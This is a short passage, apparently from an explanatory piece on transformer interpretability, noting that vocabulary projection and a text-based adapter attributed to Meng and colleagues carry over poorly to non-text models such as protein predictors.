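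All of these measurements come from models that produce text. Transformers for audio, proteins or robot control may have outputs that do not correspond to words. In a protein model that predicts amino acids, for example, vocabulary projection would rank amino acids, and researchers would still have to work out what it means when several of them score highly. An adapter like the one Meng and colleagues use also requires both models to process the same text, which a protein model cannot usefully do. Researchers would need another source of matched examples, such as proteins with written descriptions of their functions, and the resulting descriptions could cover only what those examples contain.
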